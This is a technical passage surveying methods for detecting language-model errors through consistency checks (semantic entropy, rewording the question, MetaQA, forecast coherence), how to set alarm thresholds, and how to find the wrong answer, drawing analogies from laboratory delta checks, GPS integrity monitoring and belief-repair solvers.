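A model can express one answer in many ways. If it replies "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", a comparison of the exact words finds three different answers. Farquhar and colleagues sort the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary:

1. Ask the question ten times at a temperature of 1.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other, given the question. GPT-3.5 makes this judgment.
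3. Calculate the entropy of the clusters, a standard measure of how evenly the answers are spread among them.

If $p_i$ is the share of answers in cluster $i$, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

For example, a model asked when a bridge opened might say 1932 six times, 1930 three times and 1923 once. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 \approx 0.898.$$

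The value would be 0 if all ten answers matched and 2.303 if all ten differed. A value of 0.898 corresponds to about two and a half equally common answers. This simplest version only counts answers. The main version weights them by the probabilities the model assigned to their words, and performs about as well.

Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about a question, so it is 0.898 whichever date the user received. SelfCheckGPT's method would instead score each date against the same ten answers, giving 0.4 for 1932 and 0.9 for 1923.

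Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and school mathematics. Entropy calculated after sorting answers by meaning had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without sorting and 0.687 for a classifier trained on labelled answers.

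The method has to generate ten answers and then make two judgments, one in each direction, each time it compares an answer with a cluster. Ten matching answers take 18 judgments, and ten different ones take up to 90. The judge can also draw distinctions that don't matter. When a model gave the launch date of a British television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in two others, the method put the two versions of the date in different clusters and raised a false alarm.

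Later versions address some of these weaknesses. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes methods that measure how similar answers are instead of sorting them into clusters, and others that correct for meanings missing from the sample. An answer that a model gives 5% of the time will be absent from ten samples about 60% of the time.

Results for some newer, small models appear in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026). The table shows the AUROC of semantic entropy on three datasets:

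| Model | TriviaQA (trivia) | BioASQ (biology) | MedicalQA (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.737 | 0.688 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.717 | 0.648 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.777 | 0.701 |

For Llama, the AUROC of semantic entropy was almost 0.2 lower on medical questions than on trivia. On the medical questions, a simpler measure based on the probability the model gave to its own answer reached 0.690, slightly higher than semantic entropy, and required no resampling.

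Scores were lower still on the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), where semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.595 and a check modelled on SelfCheckGPT had 0.579. Combining 31 measures, including agreement across rewordings, raised the AUROC to 0.825 in the best run.

### Rewording the question

Resampling can't expose a wrong answer that the model gives every time. In an example from *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a model repeatedly and wrongly answered that 3691 is not prime, even as its explanation changed from divisibility by 7 and 13 to divisibility by 7 and 19. When asked whether 3691 is divisible only by 1 and itself, the model correctly answered yes.

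Their method, also called SAC3, looks for such conflicts:

1. Ask a language model for ten questions that mean the same as the original.
2. Ask whether each really does mean the same, and discard any that do not.
3. Put each remaining question to the model once.
4. Ask whether each new question and its answer, taken together, mean the same as the original question and answer. The score is the share that do not.

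The last step compares questions and answers together because a rewording can reverse the correct answer. For example, "Yes, 3691 is prime" agrees with "No, 3691 has no factors besides 1 and itself", even though one starts with "Yes" and the other with "No". With ten rewordings, the method takes about 31 calls after the first answer, while resampling ten answers and comparing them takes 20. Most of the benefit came from the first five rewordings.

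The table compares the AUROC of the two methods on answers to four sets of questions, with GPT-3.5 as the model under test:

| Questions | Same question again | Rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a number is prime | 0.659 | 0.994 |
| Whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college | 0.561 | 0.997 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.742 | 0.813 |
| Natural Questions (real Google searches) | 0.705 | 0.772 |

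The nearly perfect scores in the first two rows are misleading. The researchers wrote the wrong answers for these tests themselves. Every number was prime, and the correct answer about senators was always no. A model that called every number prime would therefore get a perfect AUROC on the first test without doing any arithmetic.

The last two rows are a better guide, because GPT-3.5 generated the answers and people labelled them. On both datasets, rewording improved the AUROC by about 0.07, and it beat resampling by 5 to 8 points for GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. SAC3 has an optional step that uses a second model, but the figures in the table were obtained without it.

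### When rewording breaks a correct answer

Rewording can also cause false alarms, when a model answers the original question correctly and a reworded version incorrectly.

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, measured how often this can happen. They trained a small model to write rewordings that keep a question's meaning but provoke wrong answers. They then tested other models only on questions that those models had first answered correctly. These are some of the results for SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions:

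| Model | Wrong after one rewording | Wrong on at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 26% |

GPT-5 was also the most stable on the two other datasets, where one rewording made it wrong 8% and 6% of the time. But larger models were not always more stable. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, one rewording made DeepSeek-R1 wrong 50% of the time and Qwen2.5-3B 38% of the time.

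Ordinary rewordings should cause fewer errors than ones designed to cause them. Some of the apparent errors may also be correct answers to questions whose meaning had changed. The same language model judged meaning during training and testing, so training may have favoured changes in meaning that this model tends to miss.

The results still show that the scoring rule affects how many correct answers a check flags. A check that raised an alarm whenever any of these five rewordings got a different answer would flag at least 26% of GPT-5's correct answers on SimpleQuestions. If the check instead averaged the results and used an alarm level of 0.5, one different answer out of five would score 0.2 and raise no alarm.

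### Training a detector on rewordings

Rewordings can also help train a detector. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained small models to decide whether a document supports a claim. They made a second version of each training example by translating it into French and back. During training, they penalized the detector if it gave the two versions different probabilities or got the second version wrong. The penalty's weight grew for as long as the conflict lasted.

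They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Their best detector had an average F1 of 79.7% across 11 datasets, compared with 78.5% for the best earlier detector they tested. The improvement was small and depended on the translation language. Translating through Chinese gave 78.9% and through Spanish 78.4%, which is below the earlier detector. Dropping the requirement that the two versions get the same probability lowered the French result to 77.4%.

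The detector uses much less compute than SAC3 because it needs only one call to a small model for each claim. But it needs labels, since it is trained on claims marked by whether the documents support them. Because it is also trained on rewordings, testing it with rewordings is less informative, much as a tracker trained on round trips can pass a round-trip test without following its target.

### Asking whether the answer is true

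The method in Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, leaves the question alone and rewords the answer. It is called MetaQA and has four steps:

1. Ask the model for a short answer in a full sentence, such as "Baseball is the most popular sport in Japan".
2. Ask it to write several sentences with the same meaning and several with the opposite meaning.
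3. In separate prompts, ask the model whether each sentence is true. It can answer yes, no or not sure.
4. Score each reply 0 if it agrees with the original answer, 1 if it conflicts and 0.5 if the model is not sure. Average the scores and flag the answer if the result is at least 0.5.

With ten sentences, this takes about 12 calls after the first answer, two to write the sentences and ten to judge them. For GPT-4o, a check used about 1,600 tokens (pieces of words), compared with about 1,900 for SelfCheckGPT and 100 for a plain answer.

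A model may repeat a popular myth when asked an open question but reject it when asked whether it is true, so MetaQA can catch some errors that resampling misses. One model said that people use about 10% of their brains. SelfCheckGPT gave this answer a score of only 0.2 because most of the resampled answers repeated the myth. MetaQA gave it 0.75 after the model judged all four rewordings of the answer to be false.

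Including sentences with the opposite meaning helps catch models that tend to agree with everything. If a check used only sentences with the same meaning, a model that always said yes would pass every time. With equal numbers of both kinds, it would score exactly 0.5 on every question. The check would flag all its answers, but the scores wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Yang and colleagues tested four models on 1,582 questions about common misconceptions, combinations of facts, and facts that change over time. These are the averages across the three datasets for GPT-4o:

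| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.625 | 0.306 | 0.403 |
| MetaQA | 0.699 | 0.504 | 0.584 |

MetaQA also had a higher average F1 than SelfCheckGPT for GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For Mistral 7B, MetaQA scored 0.435 and SelfCheckGPT scored 0.205. MetaQA's overall F1 was at least 16% higher at every alarm level tested between 0.2 and 0.7.

The comparison may have put SelfCheckGPT at a disadvantage, though. Yang and colleagues report a temperature of 0.1 in all their experiments, while Manakul and colleagues drew their extra responses at 1. If Yang and colleagues also used 0.1 for SelfCheckGPT's responses, those responses would have varied very little, and the method relies on that variation to detect errors.

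Some of MetaQA's mistakes came from badly written opposites. For the myth about brains, the model wrote that 90% of the brain usually goes unused, which repeats the original claim. Yang and colleagues also updated the answers to 238 of the 817 questions about misconceptions, because the dataset's lists were out of date or left out correct replies. Without those updates, they would have counted some good answers as errors.

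### Following up an answer

A question about a different fact can expose an error that the model repeats however the original question is worded. One option is to reverse the question, such as by asking which country has Canberra as its capital. This works only when each question has a single answer. Otherwise, a model could correctly say that the Danube flows through Vienna, then correctly name Budapest when asked for a city on the Danube.

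Follow-up questions are especially useful for long answers. If a model writes someone's biography twice, one version may describe her family and the other her career, so there may be little to compare. Farquhar and colleagues therefore adapted semantic entropy to check one claim at a time:

1. Divide the biography into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, have a language model write questions that the claim would answer.
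3. Put each question to the original model three times.
4. Calculate the semantic entropy of the three answers and the original claim, then average it over the questions for that claim.

For example, the claim that a woman was born in Leeds might lead to the question "Where was she born?". If the new answers are Leeds, Leeds and York, then together with the original answer they form clusters of three and one, and the entropy is 0.562. A claim with five such questions would need 15 new answers, plus calls to write the questions and sort the answers.

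They tested this on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but not much other coverage online. The method separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. They also used it to discard the most suspicious claims. When they discarded up to 20% of the claims, the remaining ones were more accurate than with either of two other methods. Beyond 20%, showing the model several possible answers and asking whether the original was true worked slightly better.

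These follow-up questions ask for the same fact as the claim, so a false belief can still produce the same answer each time. It is harder for a model to pass a question about a consequence of the claim just by repeating that belief. If a model says that a novelist died in 1940 and also that she gave a speech in 1945, at least one answer is wrong. This check finds an error only if the tester picks a consequence that the model answers separately and the two answers conflict. If the model has the wrong year of death but no beliefs that conflict with it, the check will miss the error.

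Asking the same question in another language might help find errors when a model has learned a fact correctly from text in one language and incorrectly from text in another. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova included translations in their test but combined them with other alterations in a single score, so their results don't show how much translation contributed.

### Measuring conflicts between forecasts

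Forecasts are numbers, so a check can measure how much two of them conflict. The Martingale Score compares forecasts of one event as a model revises its beliefs. The checks in this part compare forecasts made at the same time about related events.

If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its opposite 0.5, a trader can make a certain profit by selling the forecaster two contracts at those prices, one that pays a dollar if the event happens and one that pays a dollar if it does not. The trader collects $1.10 and pays out $1.00.

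This calculation treats all 10-point conflicts alike. A forecaster who gives an event 0.89 and its opposite 0.01 also misses a total of 1 by 0.10, and a trader could make 10 cents by buying both contracts. But this conflict is arguably worse, because the 0.89 forecast implies an 11% chance of the opposite, 11 times the stated 1%.

Paleka and colleagues use a measure that takes this into account. They imagine a market that adjusts its prices as people trade. If a trader moves an event's price from $a$ to $b$, the trader earns $\ln(b/a)$ if the event happens and $\ln\frac{1-b}{1-a}$ if it does not. A negative amount is a loss. The size of a violation is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee by choosing new prices.

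In the example, the best choice is to move the event's price from 0.6 to about 0.5505 and its opposite's price from 0.5 to about 0.4495. If the event happens, the profit is

$$\ln\frac{0.5505}{0.6} + \ln\frac{0.5505}{0.5} \approx 0.0102.$$

If it does not happen, the profit is the same. For any pair of forecasts $p$ and $q$ for an event and its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

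This gives 0.0102 for forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5, and 0.057 for forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01. Both values are smaller than the 10 cents in the first calculation because the price moves against the trader during the trade. The measure is useful because it works for many kinds of relation, so a tester can add up violations of different rules in the same units.

Paleka and colleagues also use a second measure, which compares the actual conflict between answers with the amount that chance would normally produce. To estimate that amount, they imagine a consistent forecaster who simulates the future many times and reports how often each event occurs. This forecaster's answers would still conflict slightly because the number of simulations is limited.

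### Which forecast checks track accuracy

Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate by comparing their consistency measures with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where lower is better. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus and 1,000 questions generated from news articles, all about events in mid-2024 with known outcomes. GPT-4o combined these into groups of related questions, and another model call rejected groups that didn't fit the intended rule. The forecasters were eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, with and without instructions to reason step by step.

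The table shows how strongly the guaranteed profit from each check correlated with the Brier score, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. A positive number means that the less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Rule | Forecasting sites | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two conditionals | The same rule extended to three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
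| And | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Opposite | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | Equivalent questions get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Implication | If A implies B, P(A) is no higher than P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| And plus or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
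| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of P(A if B) and P(A if not B), weighted by the chances of B and not B | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and P(B), and no higher than their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional checks were the most reliable on both sets of questions. One such check is that if a party has a 50% chance of winning an election and a 40% chance of passing a bill if it wins, the chance that it does both must be 20%.

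One possible explanation is that conditional checks are harder to pass with uninformative answers. A forecaster who says 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks. The other three, the two conditional checks and "but", have the highest correlations on the news questions. The pattern is weaker on questions from the forecasting sites, where "but" has a correlation of only 0.20.

The individual correlations are not very reliable. Eight models tested in two ways give at most 16 forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues left out any that did worse than always answering 50%. With 16 unrelated points, chance alone would produce a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5 about one time in 20. Since there are ten checks and two sets of questions, some of the apparent differences are probably due to chance.

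Better models also tend to be more consistent and more accurate, which could produce a correlation even if consistency had no direct connection with forecasting. For comparison, the models' error rates on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 on questions from the forecasting sites and 0.38 on the news questions. The correlations for the combined profit measure were only slightly higher, at 0.62 and 0.49. Those for the second measure, based on simulations, were clearly higher, at 0.85 and 0.66.

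These correlations compare whole forecasters, so they might help someone decide which model to trust on questions without known outcomes. Paleka and colleagues have prepared 3,000 checks for this purpose from questions about events up to 2028. But the correlations don't show how likely a particular inconsistent forecast is to be badly wrong, or how many bad forecasts pass the checks.

Failure rates for different checks aren't directly comparable either, because some checks are easier to pass by chance. On questions from the forecasting sites, o1-mini failed 58% of the "opposite" checks but 27% of the "implication" checks. Two unrelated numbers will pass an implication check about half the time, because only their order matters, but they will rarely add up to exactly 1, as the opposite check requires.

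Inconsistency was associated with error for both forecasts and factual answers, but the association varied with the dataset. For the "opposite" check, it reversed on the news questions, where forecasters whose probabilities for an event and its opposite conflicted more tended to be slightly more accurate.

Paleka and colleagues also tested whether removing conflicts would make forecasts more accurate. They took GPT-4o-mini's forecasts for related questions and replaced them with the prices a trader would have moved them to. In the earlier example, 0.6 and 0.5 would become about 0.55 and 0.45. Repeating this up to four times made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used to adjust them, but did not reliably improve their consistency on other checks or their Brier scores. The adjustment makes two probabilities agree without using any new information about the event.

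## Setting the alarm level and finding the wrong answer

Many small conflicts between a model's answers come from chance, so anyone running a consistency check has to decide how large a conflict should raise an alarm. They then have to work out which answer is wrong.

### Measuring ordinary variation

Radar engineers can set a chi-square gate because they measure the radar's noise in advance. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to repeat the same query many times, with the settings that will be used in practice, and record how much the answers vary. Suppose repeated forecasts for the same question have a standard deviation of 3 points. If the errors in the forecasts for an event and its opposite are independent, the sum of the two forecasts has a standard deviation of 3√2, or about 4.2 points. With no other fault, the sum would be within 8.3 points of 100% about 95% of the time.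 A sum of 103% is therefore within the normal range, but 112% suggests a problem beyond noise.

Hospital laboratories use similar arithmetic. A delta check compares a patient's test result with the same patient's previous result and raises an alarm if the change is too large. Laboratories began using delta checks in the 1970s to catch samples labelled with the wrong patient's name. According to *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*, laboratories can base the alarm limit on a reference change value, the largest change that ordinary variation would usually produce. Part of that variation comes from the instrument, and laboratories measure this part by repeatedly testing identical material.

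A patient's blood also changes from day to day. For creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, Yilmaz, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Moving percentage of failed delta checks*, put the instrument's variation at 2.5% and the variation within one person at 4.7%. If both are normally distributed, 95% of the changes between two results from a stable patient will be smaller than

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{2.5^2 + 4.7^2} \approx 14.8\%.$$

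Repeating an identical query to a language model shows only how much its answers vary at random. Rewording the question usually adds more variation. A tester who plans to compare answers across rewordings should therefore also measure how much the model's correct answers vary across them, which requires some labels.

Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021), in *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, set the limits more directly. They collected the changes between patients' consecutive results for 19 quantities and used the 5th and 95th percentiles as limits. This needs no labels, but it fixes the alarm rate for all results, which may include errors. When errors are rare, this makes little difference. If a check flags 5% of 10,000 answers and 9,500 of the answers are right, it flags at most 5.3% of the right ones, even if every alarm is false.

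### Base rates and costs

Most of a check's alarms can be false even when it rarely flags right answers. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers and 500 are wrong. A check that flags 40% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones raises 200 correct alarms and 475 false ones. About 30% of its alarms are correct, even though it is eight times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one.

Precision falls as errors become rarer, and delta checks have lost precision as barcodes and automation have reduced sample mix-ups. Ovens and Naugler (2012), in *How useful are delta checks in the 21st century?*, swapped some of the results from about 8,000 hospital patients and tested whether published delta checks would detect the swaps. They calculated a precision of 58% if one sample in 100 is swapped, 12% for one in 1,000 and 1.4% for one in 10,000. These figures are too high, because they combine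 the highest recall of any check (82.8%) with the lowest false alarm rate, which came from a different check. The check with 82.8% recall also flagged half of all correct results, so with one swap in 1,000 samples, only about one in 600 of its alarms would be real.

Machine learning has improved the checks but has not removed the problem. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* (Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to compare nine blood measurements from consecutive samples, with an AUROC of 0.98. When the researchers had swapped about half of the pairs, 94% of the model's alarms were right. But they estimate that only about one sample in 200 is swapped in practice. At that rate, only 17% of alarms are right when the alarm level is set to catch 80% of swaps.

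Whether 17% is good enough depends on costs. If reviewing an answer costs $c$ and missing an error costs $L$, a review is worthwhile when the answer's probability of being wrong is greater than $c/L$. For example, if a review costs £10 and a missed error costs £100, any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong is worth reviewing. This assumes that the reviewer always recognizes an error.

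The average precision can make a lower alarm level look better than it is. For 100,000 samples with 500 swaps, Sürmeli and colleagues' figures imply the following:

| Swaps caught | Alarms | Alarms per swap caught |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (50%) | about 730 | 2.9 |
| 400 (80%) | about 2,320 | 5.8 |
| The extra 150 | about 1,590 | 10.6 |

A laboratory that moves from the first level to the second should therefore ask whether catching one more swap is worth 10 or 11 more investigations. The exact numbers are uncertain because the confidence interval for the 17% precision runs from 14% to 26%.

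Sometimes the alarm level depends on the number of reviewers. Sürmeli and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which a laboratory picked the five most suspicious samples each week and tested their blood groups. This keeps the workload constant, but the laboratory will miss some swaps in any week with more than five.

Too many alarms can also make people stop responding to them, and errors then go unnoticed even if the check flags 80% of them. In *To Delta Check or Not to Delta Check That Is the Question*, Karger (2017) describes how staff in the laboratory she directed had come to ignore certain alarms because they had no time to assess each one.

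### Running many checks

Running several checks on the same answer makes a false alarm more likely. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro's limits flag 10% of ordinary changes in each quantity. If a patient had all 19 tests and the results were independent, the chance of at least one alarm would be $1 - 0.9^{19}$, or 86%. Blood results tend to rise and fall together, so the real figure is probably lower, but it would still be far above 10%.

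The simplest correction is to divide the acceptable rate of false alarms by the number of checks. With four checks and a limit of 10%, each check may flag at most 2.5% of right answers. This keeps the overall rate within the limit but can miss an answer with moderately suspicious scores on several checks.

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, use a less wasteful correction. They combine four scores that measure how much a model's answers to one question vary, including semantic entropy and the overlap in wording:

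1. Collect about 1,000 questions that the model is known to answer correctly, and calculate all four scores for each.
2. Calculate the same scores for a new question.
3. Convert each score into a p-value, which is roughly the share of the 1,000 questions that look at least as suspicious. If 29 do, the p-value is (1 + 29)/(1 + 1,000), or about 0.03.
4. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare each with its own limit. Raise an alarm if any p-value is within its limit.

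For $K$ scores and a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$, the limit for the $j$th smallest p-value is roughly

$$\frac{j}{K} \times \frac{\alpha}{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{K}}.$$

With four scores and $\alpha = 10\%$, the limits are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. P-values of 0.030, 0.034, 0.035 and 0.200 would raise an alarm because the third, 0.035, is below its limit of 0.036. The simple correction would miss this answer because no p-value is below 0.025. The full method makes the limits slightly stricter to allow for having only a sample of correctly answered questions.

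At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the combined method caught 82% to 91% of wrong cases on TriviaQA, depending on the language model, and 57% to 71% on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. It was the best method in only three of the eight tests, but it never did very badly. Overlap in wording was the best score for two models on CoQA but caught only 30% of wrong cases for one model on TriviaQA.

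These results don't test the promised limit on false alarms, because the researchers adjusted the threshold in each experiment to reach 10%. They also acknowledge that 1,000 questions are too few for a strong guarantee. Their definition of a wrong case may also have made detection easier, because scores based on variation are good at finding questions with a mix of right and wrong answers. They counted a question as correctly answered only if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers resembled the reference answer, so a question with 15 right answers and five wrong ones counted as wrong.

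The method limits false alarms when several scores are used to check one question, but it doesn't limit the total across many questions. If 9,500 of 10,000 answers are right, a 10% false alarm rate still allows 950 false alarms. Even if the method caught 90% of the 500 wrong answers, only 32% of the answers it flagged would be wrong.

### Real changes that look like errors

Some false alarms come from noise, and others come from real but unusual events. A patient's haemoglobin may fall sharply because the patient is bleeding. The delta check correctly detects the change, but the result is accurate, and a laboratory that discarded it would be hiding important evidence of the bleeding.

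In *Delta check practices and outcomes*, Schifman, Talbert and Souers (2017) measured how often alarms come from real errors. They asked 49 laboratories to record what happened after delta check alarms in 4,505 rounds of testing. Only 234 rounds (5.2%) involved a testing problem, such as a clotted or contaminated sample. Just 12 involved a mislabeled sample, the problem that delta checks were invented to find. Changes in the patient's condition explained 1,472 rounds, or about a third. The true number of errors could be higher than 234, because the laboratories did not investigate every alarm.

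The choice of test made a large difference. Problems turned up in 2.8% of the rounds with an alarm for urea nitrogen and 26.1% of those with an alarm for the concentration of haemoglobin in red blood cells, although the second figure is based on only 46 rounds. The Croatian guidelines *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* advise laboratories to use delta checks only for tests that doctors order often and whose results vary much less within one person than between people. By the same reasoning, it is better to check a language model on facts that rarely change, such as a person's place of birth, than on share prices.

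*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, by the NASA scientists Bhartia and McPeters (2018), differs from the popular account of the discovery, which is the best-known story about software rejecting a real surprise. In the popular account, NASA's software discarded low satellite readings as errors, and nobody at the agency noticed until British scientists published their ground measurements in May 1985.

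The software estimated ozone using 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, whose totals ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units. It couldn't reliably process readings far outside that range, so it flagged them. Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know?* (2017) gives the lower limit as 180. Computers were slow and NASA was months behind, so staff didn't process the October 1983 readings until June 1984. They noticed the unusual number of flags within hours and soon ruled out a fault in the satellite.

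They then compared the readings with those from a trusted ground station at the South Pole, which had recorded normal values, about twice as high. But the station was wrong, apparently because of an operator's mistake. New data from the station in October 1984 agreed with the satellite, and in December the team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference planned for the following August. The British paper came out between the submission and the conference.

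Bhartia and McPeters worked for the agency they are defending, but the conference summary supports them because it predates the British paper. Joseph Farman, who led the British team, remembered events differently. In an interview that a reader quotes below Schmidt's article, he said NASA had been flagging about 70% of the October data with nobody looking at it. In both accounts, NASA kept the flagged readings, so its scientists could go back and use them.

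A single flagged reading is weak evidence, but a sudden rise in the share of flagged readings is much stronger. For this reason, Yilmaz and colleagues monitor the share of failed delta checks across patients and treat a rise as a sign that an instrument may be faulty. In Antarctica, the rise came from a real change in the atmosphere. Likewise, a jump in flagged answers about one company could mean that the company has changed or that the model has become less reliable.

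### Which of the conflicting results is wrong?

NASA's staff had two conflicting sources and reasonably trusted the one with the better record. Laboratories often assume that the newer result is wrong. In an article on the delta check study, Ford (2015) reports that laboratories examined the current sample 36 times as often as the previous one, even though 23.8% of testing problems involved the previous sample. Two conflicting results are not enough to identify which one is wrong, and satellite navigation illustrates how much more information is needed.

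A GPS receiver has to work out its position in three dimensions and the error in its own clock, which makes four unknowns. Each satellite supplies one measurement. With four satellites, some combination of position and clock error will fit the measurements exactly, so a faulty signal shifts the calculated position without creating a conflict between the measurements.

With five satellites, a large fault usually means that no position fits all the measurements. The receiver can detect the fault but can't identify its source, because whichever satellite it leaves out, the remaining four fit perfectly.

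With six satellites, a receiver can find a faulty one by leaving out each in turn. The remaining five measurements agree only when the faulty satellite is left out, so the receiver can exclude it and keep navigating. Engineers call this receiver autonomous integrity monitoring. The Federal Aviation Administration (2009) notes in briefing slides that an altimeter can replace one satellite.

Even six satellites may not be enough if they are badly placed in the sky. An analysis in the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) estimated how often receivers could meet the requirements for landing approaches, assuming 21 working satellites and the deliberate errors that the US military then added to civilian signals. Receivers without an altimeter could detect faults 71% of the time but identify the faulty satellite only 38% of the time. Detection was enough for an aircraft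 with a backup navigation system, but an aircraft that relied on GPS alone also needed to identify the faulty satellite.

*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a landing system in which a neural network finds known points on a runway, such as its corners, in a camera image. Software then uses those points to calculate six unknowns that describe the aircraft's position and orientation. Each corner gives two numbers, so four corners give eight, and the two extra numbers make it possible to detect a conflict. But leaving out any one corner leaves six numbers for six unknowns, which will fit whichever corner is missing, so four corners can reveal a fault but not show which corner is wrong. If other instruments supply the aircraft's orientation, only three unknowns remain, and the same four corners can be enough to identify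 the bad one.

Finding the wrong measurements is harder when there could be several, because the receiver may have to test every combination. *Greedy Detection and Exclusion of Multiple Faults using Euclidean Distance Matrices* (2024) points out that more than 48 navigation satellites can be in view over Denver. With 48 satellites, there are 48 ways to leave out one, 1,128 to leave out two and 194,580 to leave out four. The article proposes a faster method that doesn't test every combination.

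### Majority voting

When several outputs should all be the same, only one value is unknown, so two outputs are enough to detect an error and a third can show which one is wrong. If a model is asked in three different wordings when a bridge opened, and it answers 1932, 1932 and 1930, then 1930 is the answer most likely to be wrong.

Voting helps most when errors are independent. If each answer to a yes-or-no question has an 80% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time and a majority of five 94.2%. Answers from the same model are rarely independent, so the improvement is usually smaller, and voting makes things worse when most of the answers are wrong.

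Some sources should also get more weight in the vote than others. For independent yes-or-no answers, the best weight for a source that is right with probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A source that is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, while one that is right 80% of the time gets 1.39. Two of the weaker sources have a combined weight of 2.77, so the stronger one should narrowly win when both disagree with it.

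### Repairing a set of answers

Voting doesn't work when the answers are about different things. A more general method is to look for the smallest set of answers that would have to change to make everything consistent. Suppose a language model gives these answers about bats:

| Statement | Model's answer | Model's confidence | Cost of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bat is a bird | True | 60% | 0.41 |
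| A bat is a mammal | True | 90% | 2.20 |
| A bat has feathers | False | 80% | 1.39 |

The answers break two rules: nothing is both a bird and a mammal, and every bird has feathers. Changing the first answer to "false" satisfies both rules. Keeping it would mean changing both of the other answers, so the first is the most likely to be wrong.

The third statement matters for the same reason as the sixth satellite. With only the first two statements, changing either answer would restore consistency, and the model's confidence would be the only basis for choosing between them.

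The penalties in the table use the same formula as the voting weights. Changing the first answer has a penalty of 0.41, while changing the other two has a penalty of 3.58. If the model's confidence is accurate and its errors are independent, the repair with the lowest penalty gives the most probable set of correct answers.

Three true-or-false answers have only eight combinations, but 100 answers have about $10^{30}$. Researchers therefore use a maximum satisfiability solver, a program that searches for the combination with the lowest total penalty without trying them all. BeliefBank, which Kassner and colleagues introduced in 2021, stores a model's answers to questions about animals and plants and uses such a solver to change the ones that conflict. It can also include related answers in the prompt when it asks the model a new question. ConCoRD, from Mitchell and colleagues in 2022, collects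 several possible answers to each question and uses a second model, instead of handwritten rules, to predict which of them conflict.

Both systems also allow a rule to be broken for a penalty, because some rules have exceptions. For example, a model's correct answers that a platypus is a mammal and that it lays eggs would break the rule that mammals don't lay eggs. If the penalty for breaking the rule is smaller than the penalty for changing either answer, the solver keeps both answers.

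A repair can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the model had said that bats have feathers, and one of the rules was that only birds do. The smallest repair would be to change "a bat is a mammal" to "false", which would make the answers consistent but all wrong. Paleka and colleagues also found that adjusting GPT-4o-mini's probabilities to make them consistent didn't reliably improve its forecasts.

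### What to do after an alarm

The easiest response to an alarm is to ask again. This can help if the conflict came from random variation, but people shouldn't keep asking until the alarm stops. A check that flags 40% of wrong answers misses the other 60% on the first attempt. If each attempt were independent, 94% of wrong answers would pass at least once in three attempts. A safer rule is to fix the number of attempts in advance and count all of them.

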